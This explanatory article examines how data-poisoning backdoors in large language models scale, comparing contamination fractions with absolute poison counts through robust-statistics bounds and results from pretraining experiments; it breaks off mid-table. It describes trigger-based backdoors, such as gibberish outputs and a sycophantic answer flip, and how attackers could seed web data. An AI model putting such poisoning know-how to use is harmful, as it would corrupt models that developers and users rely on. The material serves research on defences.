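# Contamination fractions and absolute poison counts in backdoors of large language models

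## What do a contamination fraction and a poison count measure?

Data poisoning is the planting of examples in a machine-learning model's training data to change what the trained model does. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of public internet text, some of which almost anyone can write. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a notice from the British government's AI Security Institute, is motivated by this risk. To judge how serious the risk is, researchers need to measure how much poison an attack requires, and they have used both the poisoned share of the training data and the number of poisoned documents. Either figure can be calculated from the other for a given dataset, but they lead to very different forecasts as datasets grow.

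### Backdoors and how researchers score them

Some poisoning aims to change a model's behaviour for every user. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted documents meant to make a model favour one brand of printer or claim that California is larger than Texas. Much of the research concerns the narrower case of backdoors, which are behaviours that appear when the input contains a chosen trigger and stay hidden otherwise. The trigger can be a fixed phrase, but *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) also describes attacks triggered by a sentence structure or a writing style.

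*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example in which a developer trains a model to answer simple questions correctly even when the user guesses wrong. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model still answers Lima. An attacker adds a short phrase to some of the training questions and rewrites their answers to agree with whatever the user suggested. The finished model agrees that the capital is Quito when the phrase is in the question. It still corrects users when the phrase is absent, so an owner who tests it on normal questions sees nothing wrong.

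Such an attack is usually scored by its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoored behaviour appears. Fendley and colleagues calculate this rate as the mean of a success function that gives each triggered test prompt a value between 0 (failure) and 1 (success). Researchers also report the model's performance on untriggered prompts, since an attack that ruined that performance would soon be noticed.

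For some behaviours, researchers have to choose a cut-off for success. A common test backdoor makes the model produce gibberish, which researchers detect through perplexity, roughly the inverse of the probability that a language model assigns to the average token (a word or fragment of a word). Zhang and colleagues counted a response as gibberish when its perplexity exceeded 100. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much perplexity rose when they added the trigger, and counted a rise above 50 as success. The amount of poison an attack "needs" therefore depends on the test and the score required, so two groups could report different amounts for the same backdoor.

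### Two places to put the poison

Language models are trained in two stages, and an attacker can target either. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a corpus that can run to trillions of tokens, much of it scraped from the web and too large for anyone to read. Fine-tuning then turns this text predictor into an assistant, using a much smaller set of example requests and good answers.

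Pretraining data is easier for an outsider to tamper with than fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the snapshots that dataset builders download. Companies often check fine-tuning data by hand, though Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors supply some of it and an attacker might be among them. Fine-tuning sets are also much smaller. Those used by Souly and colleagues held between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, while their largest pretraining corpus held 260 billion tokens. The same few documents can therefore be a large share of a fine-tuning set and a tiny share of a pretraining corpus.

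### Count, total and fraction

Let *n* be the number of documents in the training data and *k* the number of poisoned ones. Then *k* is the poison count, and the contamination fraction is

ε = *k*/*n*.

Fendley and colleagues call this ratio the poison rate, as do many attack papers. The total *n* includes the poison, so with *m* clean documents the ratio is exactly *k*/(*k* + *m*). With a few hundred poisoned documents among millions, the difference between this and *k*/*m* is negligible.

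The table below holds one quantity still while the dataset grows, first the count (at 250) and then the fraction (at 0.1%).

| Documents in the training data (*n*) | ε if *k* stays at 250 | *k* if ε stays at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 1,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0025% | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00025% | 100,000 |

An attacker who must poison 0.1% of the training documents and one who must poison 250 documents need the same number when the dataset has 250,000 documents. On a smaller dataset, the first attacker needs fewer. On a dataset of 100 million documents, the first attacker needs 100,000, which is 400 times as many as the second.

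Suppose an attacker can plant at most 10,000 web pages. If the backdoor takes hold at a contamination fraction of 0.1%, the attacker succeeds against a corpus of ten million documents but would need 100,000 pages for a corpus of a hundred million. The larger corpus therefore protects the model even if nobody removes the poison. If the backdoor takes hold at a count of 250, the attacker succeeds against both. The larger corpus then gives no protection, and because it draws on more sources, it offers more places to plant the 250 documents. Anthropic, which makes Claude and collaborated on the study by Souly and colleagues, concluded that creating 250 malicious documents is trivial compared with creating millions.

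A fixed fraction and a fixed count are the two ends of a range. The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs could grow as *n* raised to some power β, where *n* is the corpus size, with β = 1 for a fixed fraction and β = 0 for a fixed count. At β = ½, a corpus a hundred times larger would require ten times as many poisoned documents, compared with a hundred times as many under a fixed fraction.

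The forecast also depends on the attacker. If the threshold is a fixed fraction, larger corpora are safer against an attacker whose resources stay constant as the corpus grows. But an attacker who controls a steady 0.1% of all the pages that web crawlers collect would meet a 0.1% threshold at any corpus size. If the threshold is a fixed count, that attacker's position improves each time the corpus grows. Larger corpora are therefore safer only if the threshold grows with *n* and the amount of poison the attacker can place grows more slowly than the threshold.

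### Why the corpus grows with the model

Developers enlarge their corpora mainly because larger models need more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives the standard account of how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more data. It reports training over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and concludes that the number of tokens should double each time the number of parameters doubles. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained at about that ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal.

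The reasoning takes a few lines. Write *N* for the parameters and *D* for the training tokens. The fitted formula for the loss, meaning the model's average prediction error, is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *E* is error that no amount of scaling removes and the other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. (The β here is a fitted exponent, unrelated to the one above.) Training costs roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget more of one means less of the other. The loss is lowest where α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β. The two exponents turn out to be nearly equal, and in that case the best ratio *D*/*N* is (*B*/*A*)^(1/α), which does not depend on the budget at all. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives α ≈ 0.35 and *B* ≈ 2.85*A* as values that recover the familiar figure, and 2.85^(1/0.35) is indeed about 20.

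At a poisoning threshold of 0.1% of all tokens, the poison comes to 12 million tokens for a Chinchilla-optimal model with 600 million parameters, 260 million for one with 13 billion parameters, and 1.4 billion for Chinchilla itself. The poisoned documents in the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so an attacker on Chinchilla would need over 800,000 documents of that length. Anthropic objects to percentages because experimenters who use them have to assume amounts of poison that would probably never exist in the real world.

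Chinchilla-optimal training also makes it hard to separate the effect of model size on poisoning from the effect of more clean data. Under the 20-to-1 rule, the data grows with the model, so comparing a small model with a large one changes both at once. Souly and colleagues note that these changes could have opposite effects, because more clean data might weaken the poison but larger models also learn from fewer examples. A constant poison count across model sizes could in principle result from these effects cancelling out. Separating them requires training the same model on different amounts of text.

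Earlier experiments could not show whether a backdoor's success depends on the fraction of poisoned data or the absolute count, because they kept the corpus size fixed. Zhang and colleagues trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, all on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens, and changing the fraction changed the count proportionally. They stated their poisoning budget as a fraction, as was normal, but a count would have described the same runs equally well. Souly and colleagues used larger corpora for larger models, held the count fixed, and reported that 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor at every size they tried.

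The 20-to-1 rule is only approximate in practice. Research summarised in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found that higher-quality data lowers the best ratio. Many developers now deliberately train far past it, because a small model with a lot of training is cheap to run. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), the open model OLMo-7B was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount, and Llama 3 70B was reportedly trained on 15 trillion, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. Clean data per parameter has therefore increased a great deal, and whether this protects models in use against poisoning is an open question.

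### Documents, tokens and training steps

In the formula ε = *k*/*n*, *k* and *n* can count documents or tokens. Documents are the natural unit for an attacker, who publishes pages, and for a defender, who has to find them. However, corpus sizes are reported in tokens, and many published rates are token rates. For example, Zhang and colleagues' budget of 0.1% means one billion poisoned tokens in every trillion.

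The document rate and the token rate agree only if poisoned documents are, on average, as long as ordinary ones. Suppose a corpus has a hundred million documents averaging 1,000 tokens, and 250 of them are poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in all. The document rate is then 0.00025% and the token rate 0.00042%, a difference too small to matter. The difference can be larger, because, as Anthropic remarks, an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the corpus can always make that page bigger. A low document count therefore doesn't guarantee that few tokens are poisoned.

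Poisoning can also be measured in training steps, perhaps the unit closest to what the model learns from. In each step, called a gradient step, the computer processes a batch of text sequences together and adjusts the model's parameters once to reduce the error on that batch. In part of their work, Souly and colleagues continued the training of Pythia, an open family of models, with 1,024 sequences per batch. At a contamination fraction of 0.1%, such a batch contains one poisoned sequence on average. At 0.001%, only about one batch in a hundred contains a poisoned sequence, and it rarely contains more than one, so the poison count nearly equals the number of poisoned steps. At 5%, each batch contains about 50, so a thousand poisoned sequences supply only about 20 poisoned steps. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn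 a backdoor. If so, the document count would be a good stand-in for the number of poisoned steps at low rates and a poor one at high rates.

The number of passes over the data also matters, since some fine-tuning runs make one pass and others make many. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues normally trained their models for ten passes, so 5,000 poisoned examples meant 50,000 exposures to poison, with the contamination fraction unchanged.

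The fraction can still be a good measure for other questions. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) uses it to study how much corrupted tokens lower a model's overall quality on clean text, with no trigger involved.

### Dilution

Dilution means lowering the contamination fraction ε by adding clean data while the poison count stays the same. It is attractive as a defence because nobody has to find a single poisoned document. Halving ε takes roughly a doubling of the corpus, and developers were enlarging their corpora anyway. There were decent reasons to expect dilution to work. Training minimises an average error over all the data, which Halder and colleagues write as (1 − ε) times the error on clean text plus ε times the error on poison, so each added clean document reduces the weight of the poison in that average. Robust statistics, the branch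 of statistics concerned with corrupted data, also states its best-known limit, the breakdown point, as a fraction. Attack researchers mostly reported rates, which led to the assumption, described by Clarke and colleagues, that extra clean examples should weaken a poisoning attack, or at least leave it no stronger. When Souly and colleagues went through the earlier papers on poisoned fine-tuning, they found none that examined how an attack's success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

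## What does a guarantee stated as a tolerable fraction promise?

Robust statistics is the study of how far an estimate can go wrong when some of the data come from the wrong source. Its theorems usually take the contamination fraction ε as given and put a limit on the error. If an attacker contributes a fixed number *k* of the *n* documents in a dataset, ε is *k*/*n*. As *n* grows, the limit on the error shrinks towards zero for the methods that the field recommends. This result depends on conditions that are easy to overlook, one of which the ordinary average does not meet.

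### Two models of bad data

The field's usual starting point is a 1964 paper by the Swiss statistician Peter Huber. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits it with the first general mathematical definition of a model that is only approximately true. Huber supposed that every observation comes from the mixture

*P* = (1 − ε)*P*₀ + ε*Q*.

Here *P*₀ is the distribution the statistician wants to learn about, often a normal (bell-shaped) one, and *Q* can be any distribution. Each observation comes from *P*₀ with probability 1 − ε and from *Q* with probability ε. Because *Q* is unrestricted, the model covers both typing errors and deliberate sabotage. The number of bad points, those from *Q*, is random. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out that it averages ε*n* but has no cap.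 With 10,000 observations and ε = 2.5%, there would be about 250 bad points, with a standard deviation of about 16.

In Huber's model, the adversary chooses *Q* without seeing the genuine sample. Researchers now prefer a harsher assumption, the strong contamination model, which Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) define in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. The statistician fixes the sample size *n*, and *n* genuine observations are drawn. An adversary then inspects all of them and replaces up to ε*n* with arbitrary points. The statistician receives the altered set without knowing which points changed. The adversary may also know the true distribution and the estimation method. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) describes this model as standard in the field.

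An attacker who plants web pages falls between the two. They can read much of the clean corpus beforehand, as the strong model allows, but usually can't delete other people's pages. A theorem for the strong model therefore covers this attacker and stronger ones.

### The mean and the median

Suppose a researcher estimates the typical height of 10,000 men by taking the mean. Changing one record shifts the mean by one ten-thousandth of that change, so an adversary can raise the mean by 10 cm by adding a kilometre to a single record. With a million records, the adversary would have to add 100 kilometres, but still to only one record. If the researcher accepts any number as a height, one poisoned record is enough to ruin the mean at any sample size.

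The median, the middle value when the heights are in order, behaves differently. It depends on a bad record only through whether that record lies above or below the middle, so a height of a kilometre has the same effect as one of 2.2 metres. Under Huber's model, the worst an adversary can do is to put all the bad points on one side. Let the genuine heights be normal, and write Φ(*t*) for the share of them that lie below the point *t* standard deviations above the true centre. If all the bad points are above *t*, the median of the mixture sits where the genuine points below it make up half of everything:

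(1 − ε)Φ(*t*) = ½, or equivalently 2Φ(*t*) − 1 = ε/(1 − ε).

The second form is a special case of a general equation for worst-case bias in Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*. Near the centre, the normal curve has height 1/√(2π), so for small *t* the left side is about 2*t*/√(2π). Solving for *t* gives

*t* ≈ √(π/2) × ε ≈ 1.25ε.

Huber proved that no translation-equivariant method does better on this score. A method is translation-equivariant if adding 5 cm to every record adds 5 cm to its estimate.

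The table below gives the worst-case error with 250 bad records. The last column gives the median's standard error on clean data, about 1.25/√*n*. Both errors are in standard deviations of the genuine heights.

| Sample size *n* | ε with 250 bad records | Worst-case shift of the median | Standard error without any bad records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.0031 | 0.0040 |
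| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 0.00031 | 0.0013 |

If the standard deviation of height is 7 cm, the 250 false records move the median by about 2 mm in the smallest sample and about 0.02 mm in the largest. An adversary who can also delete genuine records from the other side of the median roughly doubles these shifts, to 2.5ε, because each replacement removes a record from one side and adds one to the other. The shifts still shrink at the same rate as *n* grows.

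The table also shows that the effect of the poison falls faster than sampling error as *n* grows. The shift is proportional to *k*/*n* and the standard error to 1/√*n*, so they are equal when *k* = √*n*. For 250 bad records, that happens at *n* = 62,500. In larger samples, chance variation among the clean records causes more error than the bad ones do.

The amount of poison an attack needs therefore depends on its aim. To move the median by a tenth of a standard deviation, an adversary has to control about 7.4% of the records, so the number needed grows in proportion to *n*, from 738 out of 10,000 to 73,800 out of a million. To move it by one standard error, the adversary needs only about √*n* records, which is 100 out of 10,000 or 1,000 out of a million. This is the intermediate case β = ½, halfway between a fixed count and a fixed fraction.

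In a small simulation, Fraiman and colleagues drew normal samples with a share of bad points four standard deviations from the centre, and computed intervals meant to contain the true centre 95% of the time. They used one of Huber's estimators, which averages nearby points like a mean and caps the pull of distant ones. With 10% bad points, the intervals contained the true centre 91% of the time at *n* = 20 but only 39% of the time at *n* = 200, because the intervals narrowed while the bias stayed the same. Three of the settings had about ten bad points each: 20% of 50, 10% of 100, and 5% of 200. Coverage, the share of intervals containing the true centre, rose across these from 45% to 67% to 82%. Larger samples therefore reduced coverage when the fraction was constant and increased it when the count was constant. Building intervals that keep their stated coverage under contamination is still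 a research topic, and *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) is a recent paper on it.

### Breakdown point, influence and sensitivity

The best-known summary measure of robustness in statistics is the breakdown point. Frank Hampel introduced it in his 1968 doctoral thesis, and David Donoho and Huber gave the version for finite samples in 1983. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) states it as the smallest number of observations *k* whose alteration can push the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value, divided by the sample size *n*. The breakdown point is 1/*n* for the mean and ½ for the median.

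No translation-equivariant estimator can have a breakdown point above one half. If half the points form one cluster and the other half form an identical cluster a million units away, nothing in the data indicates which cluster is genuine. An estimator that is right if one cluster is genuine will be far off if the other is. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, showed that a family of estimators reaches this limit, including the capped average that Fraiman and colleagues used.

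A high breakdown point does not guarantee a small error. With 40% contamination the median has not broken down, but its worst-case bias is already almost a full standard deviation. Davies and Gather also show how easily the breakdown point can mislead when it is used outside the settings it suits. They take an ordinary least-squares slope, which one bad point can make arbitrarily wrong, and clip it to lie between −*n* and *n*. The clipped slope still converges to the right answer on clean data, and its breakdown point is 1, the highest possible, because no amount of poison can push it outside that range. Their definition also requires the estimated quantity to have no upper limit, so it does not directly apply to an error rate, which can't exceed 100%.

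The influence function describes small contaminations instead. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats an estimator as a function of the whole data distribution and takes what is essentially its first derivative. Write *T*(*P*) for the estimate that results from distribution *P*, and δₓ for a distribution that always yields the value *x*. The influence of a point at *x* is then

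IF(*x*) = lim [*T*((1 − ε)*P*₀ + εδₓ) − *T*(*P*₀)] / ε, as ε → 0.

The influence function of the mean at a point *x* is *x* minus the true mean, which grows in size without limit as *x* moves away. For normal data, the influence function of the median is +1.25 standard deviations for every *x* above the centre and −1.25 for every *x* below.

The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function. It is infinite for the mean and 1.25 standard deviations for the median. Fraiman and colleagues describe it as the slope of the worst-case bias at ε = 0, which is why 1.25 also appeared in the calculation above. Multiplying it by the contamination fraction approximates the worst-case bias well when the fraction is small. At 2.5% contamination, the approximation is 0.031 and the true worst case is 0.032. At 25%, the approximation is 0.31 and the true worst case is 0.43.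 At 50%, where the median breaks down, the approximation is only 0.63.

The sensitivity also explains why these results come out as fractions. One point among *n* has a weight of 1/*n*, so it moves the estimate by about its influence divided by *n*. If every influence is at most some number γ, then *k* points together move the estimate by at most about γ*k*/*n*, which depends only on the ratio of *k* to *n*. If the influence has no limit, an adversary can make up for a larger *n* with a more extreme point, and the ratio no longer limits the damage. Restricting the data can restore that limit. If a researcher rejects any height above 2.5 metres, each record has a limited influence on the mean, and 250 false records do less harm in a larger sample.

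### Estimating many quantities at once

A machine-learning model has many parameters, so the relevant theorems concern estimates with a large number of coordinates, *d*. Diakonikolas and Kane consider estimating the centre of normal data with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. On clean data, the straight-line distance between the plain average and the true centre is of order √(*d*/*n*).

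Taking the median of each coordinate protects against a single extreme point but lets small errors add up. If a fraction ε of the data is contaminated, each coordinate can be off by about ε standard deviations, and over *d* coordinates the distance can reach about ε√*d*. With 10,000 coordinates and 1% contamination, that is about one standard deviation, a hundred times the error in a single coordinate. The statistician John Tukey devised a generalisation of the median that avoids this problem, but computing it is intractable in general. Efficient algorithms whose error depends on ε but does not grow with *d* appeared only in 2016, in a paper by Diakonikolas, Kane and four co-authors.

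For normal data, the best achievable error has the form

error ≤ *C*(ε + √(*d*/*n*)),

where *C* is a constant. The square root is the sampling error that would remain without an adversary, and the ε is the price of contamination. Diakonikolas and Kane give a short argument that no method can remove that ε, however much data it has. Take two normal distributions whose centres are a distance of about ε apart. They overlap so much that an adversary can add a suitable ε of noise to each and make the two mixtures identical. A statistician who sees the mixture, even with infinitely many observations, can't tell which centre is the true one.

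The error bound grows when the clean data are less well behaved. If the statistician knows only that the data have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the ε in the bound becomes ε√log(1/ε). If the statistician knows only that the standard deviation in every direction is at most σ, it becomes σ√ε, because an adversary can hide more bias among genuine extreme values. The square root makes the bound shrink more slowly as *n* grows. With *k* = 250, raising *n* from 10,000 to 1,000,000 lowers √(*k*/*n*) tenfold, from 0.16 to 0.016, while a bound proportional to ε would fall a hundredfold.

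*SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) reports that the past decade's work mainly treated the fraction of outliers as a constant, independent of the dimension *d*, though some recent papers study trade-offs between the contamination rate and the sample size. With a constant fraction, the number of samples an adversary can corrupt grows with the dataset. This is a natural worst-case assumption, and it is more generous to the adversary than a fixed batch of 250 documents.

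### How machine learning took over the unit

Researchers on data poisoning kept the fraction but changed the quantity it limits. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. An attacker who knows all *n* clean examples and the defender's method adds ε*n* poisoned ones. The attacker can't change existing examples. They justify this restriction by noting that real systems keep collecting new data, whereas altering old data would require breaking in. Their ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, so an ε of 0.3 means that about 23% of the final dataset is poisoned.

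The defender first deletes outliers, keeping only points inside a permitted region, and then trains on the rest. The attacker tries to raise the loss on ordinary test data, which amounts to making the model worse for everybody. The bound follows in a few steps:

1. The loss on test data is close to the average loss on the clean training data, provided that the model doesn't overfit.
2. Losses are never negative, so adding the losses on the surviving poison can only make the total larger.
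3. The trained model has the lowest total loss of all the available models on the clean data and surviving poison together, so its total is no higher than that of any comparison model.
4. The comparison model can be one that the defender would have obtained from clean data alone. Its total, divided by *n*, is its clean loss plus at most ε times the highest loss it has on any permitted point.

The result is

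test loss ≲ clean loss + ε × (highest loss on a permitted point).

The sign ≲ marks the approximations. The argument assumes that the model does not overfit and that deleting outliers does little harm to the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues search for the comparison model that gives the lowest bound. The search also generates a strong attack, so they can check how close the bound comes to real damage.

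They tested this on two small image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish. With an outlier filter that knew the true centre of each category, they certified that no attack at ε = 0.3 could raise the test error above 7% on the digits or 10% on the animals. The strongest attack they found reached 4%. Text was much easier to attack. On 25,000 IMDB film reviews, 3% poison, or 750 reviews, raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the same kind of filter. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, so the attacker had many ways to write poison that passed the filter.

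A real defender doesn't know the true centres and has to estimate them from data that includes the poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues used estimated centres, the digits remained safe up to ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.3, however, the attacker could shift the estimated centre, and the permitted region with it, because the estimator was essentially a mean and therefore not robust. The error on the digits rose from 1% to 40%, far above the 7% certified for the ideal filter.

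Later work raised further doubts about outlier filters. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), the same three authors devised attacks that evade several common filters. In *Sever* (2018), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, including Steinhardt from the 2017 paper, called that paper's filter brittle in high dimensions. They instead applied the methods of robust mean estimation to training itself.

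The Sever algorithm first trains a model in the normal way. It then computes a gradient for each training example, the direction of parameter change that would most quickly raise the loss on that example. Poison that has shifted the model must have gradients that are large and point in a common direction. The algorithm finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, scores each example by how far its gradient extends in that direction, deletes some of the highest-scoring examples, and retrains. It repeats this until no example's score stands out.

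The accompanying theorem assumes that at least a 1 − ε share of the examples is clean, that the gradients of the clean examples have a spread of at most σ in every direction, whatever the parameters, and that there is enough data for the average clean gradient to be close to its true value. Under these conditions, Sever returns, with probability at least 9/10, a model at which the slope of the true average loss is at most of order σ√ε, plus the imprecision of the training procedure itself. The slope measures how quickly small changes to the parameters could still reduce the loss. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false minima, a small slope also implies a loss close to the best possible. For neural networks, whose loss is not convex, the theorem still limits the slope but doesn't guarantee a good model. Steinhardt and colleagues said that their bounds don't hold for non-convex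 losses, because an attacker might steer the training into a bad local minimum.

On a spam-detection task with 4,137 emails, Diakonikolas and colleagues added poison equal to 1% of the clean data, about 41 emails. Their defence, Sever, had an error of 7.3% at worst, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other defences and 3% without poison. At 3% poison, Sever's error rose to 13.5% because some poisoned emails were classified correctly at first. These emails had zero gradient, so Sever did not detect them until it had removed other poison. A third round of filtering reduced the worst error to 7.4%. Diakonikolas and colleagues said that Sever's main assumption is that clean gradients have a small spread, and that real data often have a few directions of large spread.

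### The forecast for a fixed poison count

The table below replaces ε with *k*/*n* in each of these results. It omits the sampling error that would exist even without poisoning, and all constants except the median's.

| Result | Quantity it limits | Contribution of the poison | Effect of 100 times more data, same *k* | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of normal data | Distance from the true centre | 1.25*k*/*n* | Falls 100-fold | The estimator is the median, and *k*/*n* is small |
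| Best estimators in Diakonikolas and Kane, normal data | Distance from the true centre | *k*/*n* | Falls 100-fold | The clean data are normal |
| The same, with only the spread known | Distance from the true centre | σ√(*k*/*n*) | Falls 10-fold | The clean data have limited spread |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Average loss on clean test data | *k*/*n* × highest permitted loss | Falls 100-fold | Fixed outlier filter, convex loss, no overfitting |
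| Sever | Slope of the average clean loss | σ√(*k*/*n*) | Falls 10-fold | Gradient filtering, limited spread of clean gradients |

Every entry goes to zero as *n* grows. Each result also implies that a given amount of damage requires a minimum *k*/*n*, so the attacker needs poison in proportion to the dataset. This is the strongest form of the case for dilution, since it is proved and applies to any attacker, including one who knows the defence and all the clean data.

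The forecast assumes that the model stays the same size while the data grow. Sever's guarantee requires a sample of at least about *d*/ε, ignoring logarithms and σ. With ε = *k*/*n*, this means that the number of poisoned examples, *k*, must be at least about the number of parameters, *d*. If *k* is smaller, the defender can still use the theorem by setting ε to about *d*/*n*, but the error bound is then of order √(*d*/*n*). This bound shrinks as *n* grows if *d* is fixed. If *d* grows in proportion to *n*, the bound stays constant, so the theorem gives a defender no reason to expect improvement from scale, even though the poisoned share is falling.

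Each guarantee also applies only to a particular estimator. The median's bound doesn't carry over to the mean, and Sever's doesn't carry over to the same model trained without the filter. Steinhardt and colleagues observe that a defender who trains on everything is "doomed to failure", since a single poisoned point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily. Ordinary training minimises an average, much as the mean does. Whether a poisoned example can have unlimited influence on it depends on the loss, the model and what counts as an acceptable example, and these theorems don't show that the influence is limited.

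The other condition is that the bounds in the machine-learning results always measure an average over inputs from the clean distribution. Steinhardt and colleagues say that they study attacks that degrade a model across the board, not attacks on chosen inputs or groups of inputs, for which there are separate theorems. (Certificates that work by partitioning the training data protect individual predictions, and are stated as a number of poisoned examples.) If a proof guarantees that poison raises a classifier's error on clean inputs by no more than 0.03 percentage points, it would still hold if the classifier got every input of some kind wrong, as long as inputs of that kind made up less than 0.03% of the clean distribution.

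## How many poisoned documents did backdoors need as models and datasets grew?

The bounds in the previous section shrink when the clean data grow and the poison count stays the same. To test whether backdoors in language models also weaken, researchers have to plant a fixed number of poisoned documents in corpora of different sizes and compare the results.

### Earlier experiments and their rates

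Zhang and colleagues had instead poisoned a fixed 0.1% of the same 100-billion-token corpus for all five of their models. After ordinary fine-tuning had turned each model into a chatbot, three of their four attacks still had an effect. Two were backdoors, one that produced gibberish and one that made the model repeat the user's prompt, and the third planted false or biased beliefs without needing a trigger. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, failed. With the trigger present, the model often became incoherent but was not measurably less safe.

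They argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their data mixture, so an attacker who could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia would control up to 0.27% of the mixture. That figure holds only if Wikipedia keeps the same share of the mixture, and Wikipedia does not grow when a developer scrapes more of the rest of the web.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the smallest effective rate by repeating the gibberish attack at 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly worked at 0.001%. Every corpus held 100 billion tokens, so the rates from 0.1% down to 0.0001% correspond to 100 million, 10 million, one million and 100,000 poisoned tokens. The threshold for this backdoor was therefore between 100,000 and a million poisoned tokens, at least for a corpus of that size.

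The fixed corpus also made the models harder to compare, because the smallest had about 166 training tokens per parameter and the largest about 14. Larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating backdoor, but vulnerability to the other attacks had no clear relationship to model size, possibly because the larger models were not fully trained.

Research on image models had already given some reason to doubt that the poisoning rate determines an attack's success. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes a test that kept the rate at 1% while the training set grew from 500 images (5 poisoned) to 50,000 (500 poisoned). Some attacks became more successful as the set grew, and others less successful.

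Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, instead kept the number of poisoned images fixed as the dataset grew. They studied models that learn to match images with captions, and measured a backdoor's strength by how similarly the model represented two unrelated images when both carried the trigger, a small patch. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million examples, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it was equally strong up to a million examples but weaker at two and three million. In these models, the number of poisoned images needed therefore rose with dataset size, but slowly enough that 300 sufficed over the whole range. The abstract nevertheless gives the result as a percentage, and percentages are still common. In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining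 Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set a budget of 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus for three sizes of model, and found that attack success rose with model size.

### Seventy-two pretraining runs

In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues set the amount of poison as a number of documents rather than as a fraction of the corpus. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each the Chinchilla-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Anthropic explains that this behaviour is easy to score and that researchers can test it directly on a pretrained model. A backdoor that inserts flaws into code can only be measured reliably after fine-tuning.

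Souly and colleagues combined four model sizes with three poison counts to get 12 settings. They added another 12 by training the two smaller models on half and on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. They trained three models in each setting with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models. At regular intervals, they gave each model 300 clean excerpts of text, with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of what the model wrote next. As before, they counted a rise above 50 as success.

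In every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, but 100 were not. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model by the end of training, and by roughly 400 to 520 in the three larger ones. The smallest model also started producing gibberish about three-quarters of the way through training, while the others started around halfway. With 500 documents, the differences nearly vanished. All four models changed between about 25% and 55% of the way through training and finished with perplexity increases of 355 to 460.

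The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The contamination fraction is therefore 0.0035% for the smallest model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on 260 billion. The table gives the same calculation for every model size at the standard amount of data.

| Model parameters | Training tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (succeeded) | 500 documents (succeeded) |
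|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% | 0.0070% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.00105% | 0.0021% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.00030% | 0.00060% |
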